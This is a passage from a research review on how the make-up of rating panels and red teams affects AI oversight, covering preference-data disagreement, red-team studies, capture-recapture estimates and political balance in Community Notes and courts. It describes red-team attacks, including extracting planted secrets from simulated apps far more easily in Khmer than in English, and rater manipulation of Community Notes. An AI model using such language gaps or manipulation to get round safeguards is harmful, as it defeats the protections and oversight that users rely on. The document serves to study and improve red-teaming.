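Developers often discard the disagreement before training. The published version of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with the most disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues obtained them from its creators. Developers also commonly reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, which makes a 3–2 split indistinguishable from a unanimous vote in the reward model's training data.

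In one reward model trained this way on HelpSteer2, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers was 1.57 when raters had agreed. It was still 1.22 when they had disagreed, and 1.34 when there were strong preferences on both sides. Training on every individual rating didn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues did better with a model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, because a wide range can indicate that people will disagree. A panel organiser could send answers with a wide range to more raters, though the range wouldn't show whether the minority was right.

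### Views that never reach the raters

A minority view can be lost before raters vote if none of the available answers expresses it. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose between four answers, three of which the researchers had prepared to reflect different values. For someone struggling with a loss, for example, one answer might offer religious comfort and another secular advice. Choices varied widely within every country.

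The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 AI models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and away from tradition and security. By their measure, this matched the preferences of only 41% of people. Their main analysis ignored cases where a participant chose the fourth option, a standard AI answer, so it may understate how many people are content with the models' existing answers.

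Preference data usually contain two to four answers to each request. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the normal way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases. A religious rater shown four secular answers can pick the least bad one, and the data will record a preference for it. Adding more religious raters wouldn't help, because they would be choosing from the same answers.

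This problem affects PRISM, a 2024 dataset for which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited a demographically balanced group of people to discuss values with AI models. Zhang and colleagues call it the most diverse preference dataset openly available before theirs. They tried four common ways of adapting a model to people's preferences, and all four struggled to learn traditional or secular preferences from PRISM because the AI models' answers were too alike. The answers came from 21 models, but those models tended to express the same values.

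A simple remedy was to ask one model for four answers that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, a better result than sampling from all 21 models. Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, which makes a minority view easier to see than with three or four raters.

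If a company shows an oversight panel only the answers that the company's own software has marked as suspicious, members with unusual concerns may have nothing to flag. The organiser could let members write some of the test prompts or request answers on subjects they think the company has overlooked.

### Choosing whose predicted judgements count

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets an organiser choose explicitly which kinds of raters to count after the ratings have been collected. A model learns to predict how each rater would judge a new item, using the item's text and the rater's past ratings and background. The organiser then specifies the make-up of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system picks people from the dataset who fit, predicts their verdicts and combines them.

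In the lynching example, the choice of jurors could change the verdict. At the rates Homan and colleagues reported, a jury of twelve white raters would produce about four flags on average, and a jury of twelve Black raters about eight. A jury with six of each would produce about six, so a majority verdict could go either way. An organiser who uses ordinary majority labels makes a similar choice unknowingly, because the verdict depends on who happened to be in the rating pool.

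The method relies on good predictions. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, jury learning was often among the better approaches, but it did much worse on the large set of toxic comments. Only telling an AI model to imagine a group's point of view has had limited success. When Rastogi and colleagues gave a small model the age, gender and ethnicity of each DIVE group, the correlation between its scores and the group's rose from 0.02 to 0.23, where 1 would mean an identical ranking.

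A predicted juror is also limited to what people in the dataset have noticed before. If none of the raters understood a new slang term for a drug, a simulated jury drawn from them would probably miss it, however carefully the organiser balanced its members. Jury learning is better suited to applying known differences of opinion to thousands of similar answers. The organiser still has to justify the choice of jury. A company could choose one that rarely objected, so outsiders would need to know its make-up and how the verdicts would change with a different jury.

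### Political belief and the value of extra flags

Most of these datasets don't record raters' politics. DICES recorded raters' race, gender, age, education and sexual orientation, and DIVE grouped raters by ethnicity, age and gender. About 14% of the conversations in the smaller DICES set were on political topics, and raters had to say whether the chatbot had taken a side, but nobody can tell from their answers whether conservatives and liberals noticed different kinds of slant.

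Ali and colleagues recorded the political outlook of people rating AI output and trained models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, but their study covered only gender-related prompts and had no independent list of failures. The survey behind Community Alignment measured traditional and secular preferences, which tend to go with political divisions but are not the same. A 2021 dataset by Kumar and colleagues recorded the political leaning of people who rated more than 107,000 online comments, none of them written by a chatbot. According to Mishra and colleagues, religion, age and sexuality had the clearest effect on those ratings.

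These studies also can't show whether a group's extra flags are correct. DICES includes expert ratings for comparison, but agreeing with the experts shows only that a rater applied the company's rules as the company intended. In DIVE, the extra flags on biased images might mark failures that the policy raters couldn't see, or the raters who flagged them might have applied a stricter standard than the policy required. The raters' comments offer only a small clue, which is that White women often justified their scores by citing the harm an image might do to other people. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that this could lead them to overestimate the harm.

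Researchers could check some of the flags. Raters in DICES were asked about misinformation, so a doctor could review the advice about tea and a fact-checker could look up any disputed claim. The results would show whether the raters who flagged more had caught more errors or were only more suspicious. More expertise may not help with an image that some people find demeaning and others don't. The organiser first has to decide whether offending a particular group is enough to make an image a failure. If it is, members of that group are the obvious people to ask, and their agreement with everyone else is a poor measure of how well they rated the image.

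## Whether the make-up of a red team changes what it finds

Red teams supply many of the worst outputs that raters judge, so if no red-teamer tests a subject, even a varied panel of raters may never see the AI's failures on it.

The best-known early collection of attacks could not show whether red-teamers' backgrounds mattered. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had 324 American crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's chatbots to say something harmful. Some workers filled in a demographic survey, but Anthropic collected the data anonymously, so nobody could link a person's background to the attacks they made.

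About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, around 620 each, compared with 28 each for everyone else. At the lower rate, 30 extra recruits from an under-represented group would probably have added only about 2% to the total, unless some of them were unusually prolific. A team can therefore have varied members while a few similar people make most of the attacks.

The crowd also missed some kinds of attack. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to make the chatbots write harmful programs, even though the chatbots' training had included computer code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowd's data. Anthropic paid most of the workers for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some submitted long runs of nearly identical attempts. Today's chatbots are far more capable, so the study is now mostly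 useful for showing how much a large team can overlook.

### Telling attackers where to look

Google DeepMind's *STAR* project tried to make coverage more even by giving red-teamers detailed instructions. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot. Before each one, software generated a brief that set at random which rule to make the chatbot break, how hard to push and what sort of use to imitate, such as looking up information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the brief also named a target group, such as Black women. The red-teamers chose the topic themselves.

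The researchers then sorted samples of conversations into 20 subjects. They included Anthropic's 2022 data, a public contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, and real conversations that users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. Seven of the subjects show how much the collections differed:

| Subject | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gender and race bias, mainly about women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
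| Racism | 2% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Passwords and account security | under 1% | 12% | under 1% | 3% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Software and image analysis | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |

The instructions seem to have worked, since STAR's red-teamers concentrated on the subjects in their briefs. But they didn't clearly cover a wider range of subjects than the other teams. The three projects also used different people and chatbots, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

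The last two rows are more worrying because together they account for about 44% of the conversations that users flagged, but no more than 1.3% of any red team's. Some of that gap is harmless, because users probably flagged many answers that were merely unhelpful, and STAR's red-teamers could not upload documents as real users might. Still, three teams recruited in different ways all paid little attention to the subjects users complained about most.

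The random briefs also revealed that the chatbot was more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped content about some groups of non-white women, although there was no such difference by race or gender alone. Testing race and gender separately would have missed this. Anyone following the briefs could have helped to find it, whatever their background, because the researchers had decided beforehand to test combinations of the two.

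### Matching people to the group concerned

*STAR* also tested whether members of a group are better at finding and recognising failures that concern it. Members of the target group carried out half of the attacks on it, and outsiders carried out the rest. The researchers normally had members of the target group rate the resulting conversations, but also collected ratings from outsiders for comparison.

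| Measure | Members of the group | Outsiders |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% |
| Hate speech conversations that raters flagged | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotype conversations that raters flagged | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference in hate speech ratings is statistically reliable. Members flagged 45% of conversations for the two rules combined. The outsiders' figure is 30% in the paper's text but 38% or 39% in its tables. The table figures are much closer to the rates for the separate rules.

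Matching therefore made no clear difference to how often attacks succeeded. STAR did not report how much the failures overlapped, so the two sets of attackers could have found entirely different failures at similar rates. The briefs told every attacker which group to test, which may also have hidden an advantage that members of that group would have had in a more open exercise.

Raters who belonged to the group differed from outsiders in what they flagged, not just in how strict they were. They more often flagged indirect references to the group and flattering stereotypes about it, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark. This suggests that each set of raters noticed things the other missed, although it is based on the researchers' reading of a sample, not a count. The members' extra flags might also be false alarms under a different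 standard. STAR gave priority to members' judgement on the grounds that they have the relevant experience and are the people affected.

Two raters each chose between "definitely broke the rule", "probably broke", "probably didn't" and "definitely didn't", and explained their choice. If their answers were at least two steps apart, an arbitrator, matched to the group in the same way, read both explanations and gave a new rating with reasons. In one dispute, about a story in which two Asian girls overcome discrimination, the question was whether describing prejudice in fiction amounts to promoting it. The arbitrators usually accepted part of each rater's argument.

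This is a good way to run a second review because the arbitrator learns what each rater saw. But the threshold missed some disagreements. If one rater said "probably broke" and the other said "probably didn't", their verdicts were opposite but only one step apart, so no arbitrator saw the case. An arbitrator also wouldn't see a failure that both raters missed. The researchers were impressed by the arbitrators' reasoning but did not test whether their verdicts were more accurate.

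### Local knowledge and language

STAR's participants all lived in the United States and worked in English. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), they first held workshops to decide which biases mattered most in each country. They then tested four AI models for cultural stereotypes in English and in their own languages, while behaving like ordinary users.

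The workshops started from a list based on an American test of bias. Indian participants added caste and ranked it as their highest priority. Vietnamese participants explained that age prejudice in their country is often directed at the young, whereas an American team testing for age bias might have looked only for contempt towards old people. Participants also supplied local expressions, such as the Chinese phrase "hit the porcelain", first used of elderly people who fake injuries to get money. Someone reading a literal translation would probably see nothing wrong.

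Once someone points out that caste matters, an organiser can add it to everyone's instructions. *STAR* suggests doing this by replacing "race" with "caste" in the briefs. Varied backgrounds may therefore be most useful when a team is deciding what to test, though testers still need to know what a coded insult means to recognise it.

The experts submitted 2,209 possible failures, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them, or 60%. In an online follow-up, 308 people from seven countries took part, and annotators accepted 61% of their 3,104 submissions. The experts' submissions were no more likely to be accepted, although the two exercises covered different countries and the experts found far more failures per person.

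About 69% of the accepted failures in the first exercise were in regional languages, which IMDA takes as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. It acknowledges that the participants' command of each language influenced the result. The judges may have influenced it too, because IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English conversations, while an annotator appointed for each country scored those in that country's language. If local annotators were more sensitive to local stereotypes, as STAR's matched raters were to hate speech, they would have accepted more failures even if the chatbots had behaved equally badly in both languages.

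The second exercise largely avoided that problem. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected information from simulated AI apps. The organisers had planted a secret in each app, so the score depended on whether a participant obtained it and not on anyone's views about stereotypes.

The apps protected information better in some languages than in others. In the clearest example, a participant testing one app in English needed over an hour and 58 different techniques to obtain the secret. In Khmer, Cambodia's main language, the same app revealed it at the first request. This is a single case, and luck may have played a part, because the apps sometimes refused a request and then granted an identical one. But a team with no Khmer speaker, however much its members disagreed about other things, could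 easily have concluded that the app was fairly secure.

Neither exercise included a comparison team of outsiders, so we can't tell how many failures outsiders would have missed. The second also mixed participants from several fields, including AI research, cybersecurity and linguistics (IMDA, 2026).

### Time, access and permission to continue

The kind of team often determines how much time and access its members get. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* compares six publicly reported exercises, run mostly by companies. Crowds generally had 30 to 50 minutes per task and could use only the standard connection to the model. They tended to stick to failures that were quick to produce, and may have left harder areas untested. Handpicked experts explored risks in more detail, but they also had fewer limits on their time, and some could use versions of the model without safeguards. In two cases, testing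 lasted six or seven months.

The experts' better coverage may therefore have come from their knowledge, their extra time or both. None of the six exercises tested this by giving a crowd the same time and freedom as the experts. All six found problems, but the company did not cancel any release as a result.

Managers can also limit what a team finds. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. One of them, who worked for an outside contractor, said that the leadership had ordered his team to stop its attacks: "they were furious. They want the blue team to win." (The blue team defends the system.) Another worked at a social media company where each team member monitored a set list of keywords, and their discussions never went beyond it. Recruiting people with very different lives would have changed little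 there, because they would still have looked only for what was on the list.

Few interviewees used research on the chatbot's actual users. When Ren and colleagues asked whom they were trying to protect, the answers ranged from teenagers to customers of one shopping platform. This might help explain why red teams and users worry about such different things. The interviews can't show how common these problems are, especially outside China, but they suggest that an organiser should give a red team the right to choose some of its targets and to finish its tests.

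### Mixed teams in a security game

*The best laid plans or lack thereof* (Shreeve, Hallett and colleagues, 2021) directly compares mixed and homogeneous teams in a cybersecurity game, although the players defended a system instead of attacking one. It analyses 208 sessions with 948 players, including security specialists, managers, police officers, lawyers and students. Each team protected a small hydroelectric company by spending a limited budget over four rounds on defences such as firewalls, staff training and a check for weaknesses. The game master then followed a script to announce which attacks had succeeded, so teams that made the same choices suffered the same attacks.

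About half the teams mixed people with different kinds of jobs, and they did no better than the other teams. About 32% of the mixed teams went bust, compared with 28% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, as could the difference in losses among the teams that survived. A finer measure of how varied each team was did not reliably predict its results either. Even teams made up entirely of cybersecurity specialists did not do significantly better than average.

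A modest effect is still possible. Given the size of the groups, mixed teams could plausibly go bust anywhere from 8 percentage points less often to 16 points more often than other teams. The organisers also did not assign players to teams at random, so the mixed teams may have differed in other ways.

One likely explanation is that different jobs did not give people different ideas. Most of the 208 teams made similar choices in the first round, starting with familiar products. Recordings of eight teams of security specialists showed players insisting on a firewall without asking what it would protect. If a lawyer and an engineer have both learned that every company needs a firewall, putting them on the same team won't make them question it.

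The teams also had to agree on how to spend their money, so a player with an unusual idea needed to persuade the others. A red-teamer can usually test a hunch alone, so the null result is better evidence about panels that decide jointly than about red teams whose members work separately.

A mixed team might also ignore what its unusual members find. *The Role of Diversity in Cybersecurity Risk Analysis* (Tuma and Van Der Lee, 2022) proposes experiments to test separately whether people of different backgrounds identify different security threats, and whether people judge a colleague's analysis differently because of who wrote it. The paper does not report any results.

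### Estimating what two teams both missed

An organiser with two red teams can use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many failures neither team found. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them, and checking how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose team A finds 40 failures and team B finds 30, with 12 in common. Team A found 12 of team B's 30, or 40%. If team B's findings are a fair sample of all the failures, team A probably found about 40% of the total too. Its 40 failures then imply a total of 100:

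$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12, or 58, different failures, so the estimate is that both missed 42.

The method assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a failure whether or not the first team found it. Teams chosen for their differences will probably break that assumption. For example, a chatbot might have 80 failures, 40 in English and 40 in Khmer. Team A is better at English and finds 30 of the English failures and 10 of the Khmer ones. Team B is better at Khmer and finds 9 of the English failures and 21 of the Khmer ones. If chance alone decides which failures each team finds within a language, the teams should have about 7 English failures and 5 Khmer ones in common, or 12 altogether.

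The organiser would again estimate 100 failures, although there are only 80. The overlap is small because the teams concentrated on different languages, and the formula gives a higher estimate when the overlap is smaller. Estimating each language separately would fix this example, giving about 40 failures in each. But the organiser has to know where the teams' searches differed, which is harder if the teams differ in outlook rather than language.

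Similar teams produce the opposite error. If two like-minded teams found 40 and 30 failures with 24 in common, the estimated total would be only 50. They would have found 46 failures and would appear to have caught 92% of the total. The teams with 12 in common found 58 failures but would appear to have caught 58%. An organiser who judged the two pairs by those percentages would choose the pair that found fewer failures.

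Comparing the two teams' findings cannot reveal a blind spot they share. If the chatbot had another 50 failures in a language that neither team spoke, the counts would stay at 40, 30 and 12, and the estimate would still be 100. Small changes in the overlap also change the estimate considerably. With 9 failures in common it would be 133, and with 15 it would be 80. The organiser therefore has to decide carefully when two reports describe the same failure, particularly if some red-teamers submit many versions of one attack.

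It would be safer to also compare teams by how many planted faults each one finds. The organiser could build these faults into a test version of the chatbot, in several languages and subjects. The secrets in Singapore's second exercise worked similarly, except that the participants knew what they were looking for.

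## Politically mixed groups compared with one-sided groups

Few rating projects or red teams record their members' politics, and only a few recent studies have asked people with opposing politics to judge AI answers. So the best evidence on how political balance affects a group's judgement comes from studies of people who check news stories, edit Wikipedia or decide court cases.

### Crowds that rate news stories

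Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, had 1,128 Americans rate the accuracy of 207 news articles that Facebook's software had picked out for possible fact-checking. Each person judged 20 articles from the headline and opening lines, taking about 36 seconds per article. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 online, with up to half an hour for each.

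The fact-checkers often disagreed. All three put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49% of the time. Their accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62 overall and 0.56 for political articles.

A politically balanced crowd of eight people who knew which outlet had published each article had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average score, and a crowd of 22 had a correlation of 0.66. The crowd agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. This comparison slightly favours the crowd, because an average of three fact-checkers' scores is less erratic than any one fact-checker's score. A crowd of 26 rated a true article higher than one that wasn't true 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and between 74% and 78% for the rest.

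None of this shows that balance helped, since a one-sided crowd might have done as well. Allen and colleagues therefore compared the balanced crowd with crowds of only Democrats or only Republicans. They also tried balanced crowds whose members all scored above the median on political knowledge, or on a test of reflective reasoning.

Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, and knowledgeable and reflective people agreed with them more than others did. But at 26 members, none of these higher-agreement groups did significantly better than the ordinary balanced crowd. Their main advantage was that they needed only about half as many people to agree with the fact-checkers as much as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

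The balanced crowd judged almost as well as the best one-sided crowd. That is useful if an organiser can't tell in advance which side will judge better, or if the better side changes from one subject to the next. The result is less reassuring for the usual panel of three to five raters, which is too small for many errors to cancel out. Choosing skilled raters should matter more for a panel of that size.

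The Democrats' lead also depends on treating the fact-checkers as correct. According to a poll that Allen and colleagues cite, 70% of Republicans think fact-checkers are biased. If the three fact-checkers had a liberal bias, an all-Democratic crowd that shared it would have scored higher as a result. However, Republicans also agreed with the fact-checkers less than Democrats did on non-political articles, which political bias alone doesn't easily explain. The participants came from an online labour market and did not represent either party's voters.

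*Political motives help rather than hinder crowdsourced fact-checking* combines a survey with data from Community Notes, X's system in which volunteers correct misleading posts. People with stronger political motives flagged more posts and were at least as good as others at telling false posts from true ones, although they also showed more political bias. They most often flagged false posts that clashed with their own politics. A group of motivated people from one party would therefore catch many of the other party's falsehoods but fewer of its own, which is a good reason to recruit motivated people from both parties.

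### Wikipedia editors who disagree

Unlike Allen and colleagues' participants, who never had to deal with one another, Wikipedia editors who disagree have to settle on a single text, because each subject has only one article. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues studied more than 200,000 articles on politics, social issues and science to see whether teams whose members had opposing politics wrote better ones.

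The researchers scored each editor from -1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative), based on how much text the editor had contributed to articles about American liberalism and conservatism. A team's polarisation was the variance of its members' scores, which is 0 if everyone has the same score and 1 if half the team is at each extreme. They measured article quality with a program that predicts which of six grades Wikipedia's own editors would give an article. The program predicts the exact grade 63% of the time and is within one grade 91% of the time.

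More polarised teams had better articles on politics, social issues and science, even after the researchers controlled for length, number of edits and the editors' experience. A one-unit rise in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by 18.6 for political articles, about 2.1 for social issues and about 1.9 for science.

The first number sounds enormous, but one unit is the entire range of the scale. The variance across all editors of political articles was only 0.04. A rise of that size would multiply the odds by

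$$18.57^{0.04} \approx 1.12$$

An article with a 50% chance of a higher grade would then have about a 53% chance. For articles on social issues and science, the odds would rise by only about 3%. Political balance seems to have made a modest difference to political articles and very little to the others.

Editors argue about changes to each Wikipedia article on its "talk page", and these arguments offer clues to how disagreement might help. The most polarised third of teams discussed a slightly narrower range of subjects than the least polarised third, but used 23% more varied language. In the researchers' statistical model, polarised teams also argued at greater length, were less abusive and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules. They most often cited the rules requiring a neutral point of view and banning original research.

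Balance seems to have mattered as well as disagreement. Editors who answered a survey said conflicts were more bitter when one person tried to correct an article controlled by a like-minded group, and that these conflicts often ended with somebody being banned. This resembles Brodbeck and colleagues' finding that groups with several different opinions did better than groups with one dissenter.

Editors chose which articles to work on, so the study can't establish that polarisation caused the improvement. People willing to work with political opponents may be better editors. The score used to measure editors' politics was also weak, correlating at only 0.35 with party among 28 American editors who reported one. An article can earn a high grade even if it contains errors, because the grading program uses features of the text and does not check facts.

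Wikipedia's rules may be essential too. Its editors have a written standard of neutrality, a shared text and administrators who can lock a page. Raters who score chatbot answers separately don't have to respond to each other's objections, so mixing their politics wouldn't by itself produce this kind of debate.

### Randomly chosen partners

Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation*, avoided self-selection by pairing people at random. Their 432 participants each wrote a note to correct or add context to a misleading political post. Each then discussed it online with a partner from the same party or the other one and agreed on a joint note. Experts rated the notes' helpfulness from 0 to 10.

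The average score rose from 2.9 for individual notes to 3.4 for joint ones. Everyone wrote alone first, so some of that improvement could have come from having a second attempt.

On posts from Republican accounts, mixed pairs improved their notes by 0.78 points, compared with 0.11 for pairs of Republicans. Pairs of Democrats did about as well as pairs of Republicans, so the mixed pairs' advantage wasn't simply due to having fewer Republicans. But on posts from Democratic accounts, the make-up of the pair made no reliable difference. The advantage on Republican posts only just reached statistical significance, so this is weak evidence for mixing.

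The researchers also told half of the pairs which party each partner supported. Those pairs improved their notes by only 0.16 points, while pairs who didn't know improved theirs by 0.76. The pattern held for both Democratic and Republican raters, and for both mixed and same-party pairs. An organiser who wants a politically mixed panel should therefore recruit for it without announcing the mix or telling members each other's party, which is hard if the panel has publicly promised five conservatives and five liberals.

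### One judge from the other party

American federal appeals courts offer a larger test. They assign judges to panels of three at random, and the party of the president who appointed each judge roughly indicates that judge's politics. *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman, 2004) examined rulings on contested subjects such as sex discrimination, environmental regulation and campaign finance.

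| Who appointed the panel | Liberal rulings |
|---|---:|
| Three Democratic appointees | 61% |
| Two Democratic, one Republican | 50% |
| One Democratic, two Republican | 39% |
| Three Republican appointees | 34% |

Some of the difference between the first two rows comes from the Republican appointee's own vote, which decides the case if the other two judges disagree. But judges also voted differently depending on their colleagues. The party that appointed a judge's two colleagues predicted that judge's vote at least as well as the judge's own party did. Across the whole sample, Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51% of the time and Republican appointees 38%. The gap was much wider on panels appointed entirely by one party, where Democratic appointees were about twice as likely as Republican appointees to vote liberally.

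Sunstein and colleagues suggest several reasons. A judge who is outnumbered may be persuaded, or may decide that writing a dissent isn't worth the trouble. Like-minded judges may push each other further in the direction they already favoured. Their data can't separate persuasion from politeness. The difference matters a great deal to a panel organiser, because a rater who gives way out of politeness has noticed a failure that the panel's verdict won't show.

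The pattern didn't hold everywhere. In criminal appeals, for example, party made no difference. In abortion and death penalty cases, party predicted judges' votes, but their colleagues had no effect on them. People with firm convictions may not moderate their views when an opponent is present. If the same is true of panels overseeing AI, mixing them would have the least effect on answers about the most divisive subjects.

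Whether a ruling is liberal also doesn't determine whether it is correct. The 50% figure for one kind of mixed panel looks more moderate than 61%, but the table doesn't show that the mixed panels made fewer mistakes.

Cross and Tiller's *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998) came closer to measuring mistakes, because it compared appeals judges' decisions with an outside standard, a Supreme Court doctrine on reviewing the decisions of government agencies. Cross and Tiller expected judges to stray from the doctrine when it conflicted with the majority's politics, unless the panel included someone from the other side. That judge could act as a whistleblower by writing a dissent that showed how the majority had bent the rule, which might lead a higher court to overturn the decision. The judge might also point out a mistake the majority had made unconsciously. Cross and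 Tiller report that their data substantially supported the theory.

Later researchers have disputed why the lone judge has this influence. *Deliberation and Strategy on the United States Courts of Appeals* found no sign that judges in sex discrimination cases were trying to provoke or avoid Supreme Court review. Judges did respond to the views of the other judges in their circuit, the regional court whose full membership can rehear a panel's case. In *Panel Effects, Whistleblowing Theory, and the Role of Legal Doctrine*, Linkous and Tiller reply that this explanation neglects how legal doctrine restrains a majority.

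Both sides of that dispute point to useful precautions for a panel overseeing AI. A conservative on a mostly liberal panel has more influence if she can cite a written rule and someone outside the panel will read her objection. Otherwise, the majority can simply outvote her. A mixed panel should therefore publish its dissents, or at least send them to whoever reviews its verdicts.

### How Community Notes measures agreement

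On X's Community Notes, volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and others rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful. Software determines which notes the public sees, so no single volunteer can block or approve one. Under the original rule, at least 84% of a note's ratings had to be "helpful". Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) report in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* that a bridging algorithm replaced this simple vote-counting in March 2022.

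Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the algorithm, which they developed while working at Twitter. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n* as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

where a rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. The terms are:

- *μ*, how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ, how lenient this particular rater is.
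- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If both are positive or both negative, their product raises the predicted rating. If they have opposite signs, it lowers the rating.
- *i*ₙ, the helpfulness that remains after the other terms have explained what they can.

The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings by finding people who tend to like and dislike the same notes. It is not given data on which party they support. In the 2022 version, a note appeared publicly if its *i*ₙ was at least 0.40.

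Suppose 200 equally lenient people (*i*ᵤ = 0) rate two notes, and *μ* is 0.2. Of these raters, 180 have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of -1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helpful ratings from the 180 | 171 (95%) | 126 (70%) |
| Helpful ratings from the 20 | 1 (5%) | 14 (70%) |
| Helpful ratings overall | 86% | 70% |
| Viewpoint of the note, *f*ₙ | 0.45 | 0 |
| Remaining helpfulness, *i*ₙ | 0.30 | 0.50 |

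For note A, the equation gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.95 for the larger side and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.45 = 0.05 for the smaller, which matches the ratings. The old 84% rule would have published note A and rejected note B. The bridging algorithm does the opposite, because most of note A's support came from people who share its viewpoint.

The real calculation is stricter than this example. It penalises large values of every term, and the penalty on *i*ₙ is five times as heavy as the one on the viewpoints. The algorithm therefore attributes as much as it can to shared viewpoints before it credits the note. Wojcik and colleagues chose this because they thought it worse to publish a bad note than to miss a good one.

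A survey of Twitter users also compared the two rules. People who saw a note chosen by the bridging method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. Democrats rated the bridging notes about three percentage points more helpful than the notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans about ten points more. In a later survey wave, bridging notes reduced agreement by 26%. These surveys measured whether the notes persuaded people and whether people liked them, but not whether the notes were true.

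After a first round of scoring, the 2022 algorithm dropped raters whose early ratings matched the provisional outcome less than two-thirds of the time. Together with a similar check on people who wrote notes, this removed roughly half of the raters. It gets rid of careless and hostile people, but it would also drop someone who regularly noticed what everyone else missed, which should worry anyone who wants to copy the system for AI oversight.

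### Accurate notes that nobody sees

Most notes never appear, according to figures collected in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). From January 2021 to January 2025, 8.3% of submitted notes reached "helpful" status, after an average of 26 hours, by which time most people who would see the post had seen it. Of the posts for which somebody had proposed a note, 13.55% ended up with one. The share of notes published peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and had fallen to 8.2% by May 2025. Meta, which has adopted the same approach, published about 6%.

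The low publication rate is a problem because many of the unpublished notes are good. Truong and colleagues cite a study in which, for 74% of the misleading posts that had an accurate note, the note was never shown to users. X also keeps updating the scores as ratings arrive, and *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that a note can lose its published status if later raters disagree.

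The notes that get through seem fairly reliable. The paper *Community Notes* (2025) cites research in which notes rated helpful also tended to be accurate, at least on some subjects. It warns, however, that bridging does nothing about bias by omission, because the two sides can't agree on a note about a false post if no volunteer writes one.

Truong and colleagues estimated how often the algorithm makes mistakes by running it on simulated ratings of notes whose true helpfulness they had set. When every rater rated every note, it suppressed only 1.3% of the helpful notes. With larger datasets and realistic numbers of ratings per note, it suppressed more than 40% of them in every condition they tried, and over 80% when raters varied a lot in leniency. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful.

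The contrast between 1.3% and 40% suggests that sparse and uneven ratings cause much of the problem. A paid panel could avoid this by having every member rate every answer. That would also stop members from choosing what to rate, which would help because the simulated algorithm did worse when raters preferred notes from their own side.

Manipulation is harder to prevent. In the simulation, the system broke down completely once about 12% of raters consistently marked down helpful notes. That was enough to shift the consensus, so the check meant to remove these raters stopped working. A company whose employees or supporters made up an eighth of a volunteer panel might be able to do the same. Outsiders can at least check the calculations, because X publishes its code and data. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the algorithm and reproduced 99.7% of the notes' statuses.

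### What both sides accept in an AI answer

The same method already judges some AI-written text. Community Notes now includes notes written by AI systems, and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) uses the algorithm's helpfulness score to compare them with notes written by people. But correcting a post is a narrow task, and chatbots answer much broader political questions.

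In a 2025 study, Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer asked Americans of both parties whether each of the models' answers, including the death penalty answers described at the start of this report, favoured Democrats or Republicans. They found that the models leaned left. Using raters from both parties matters because people with strong views tend to see even balanced coverage as biased against them. A Republican might call an answer left-leaning only because of this tendency, so the same judgement from a Democrat is harder to dismiss.

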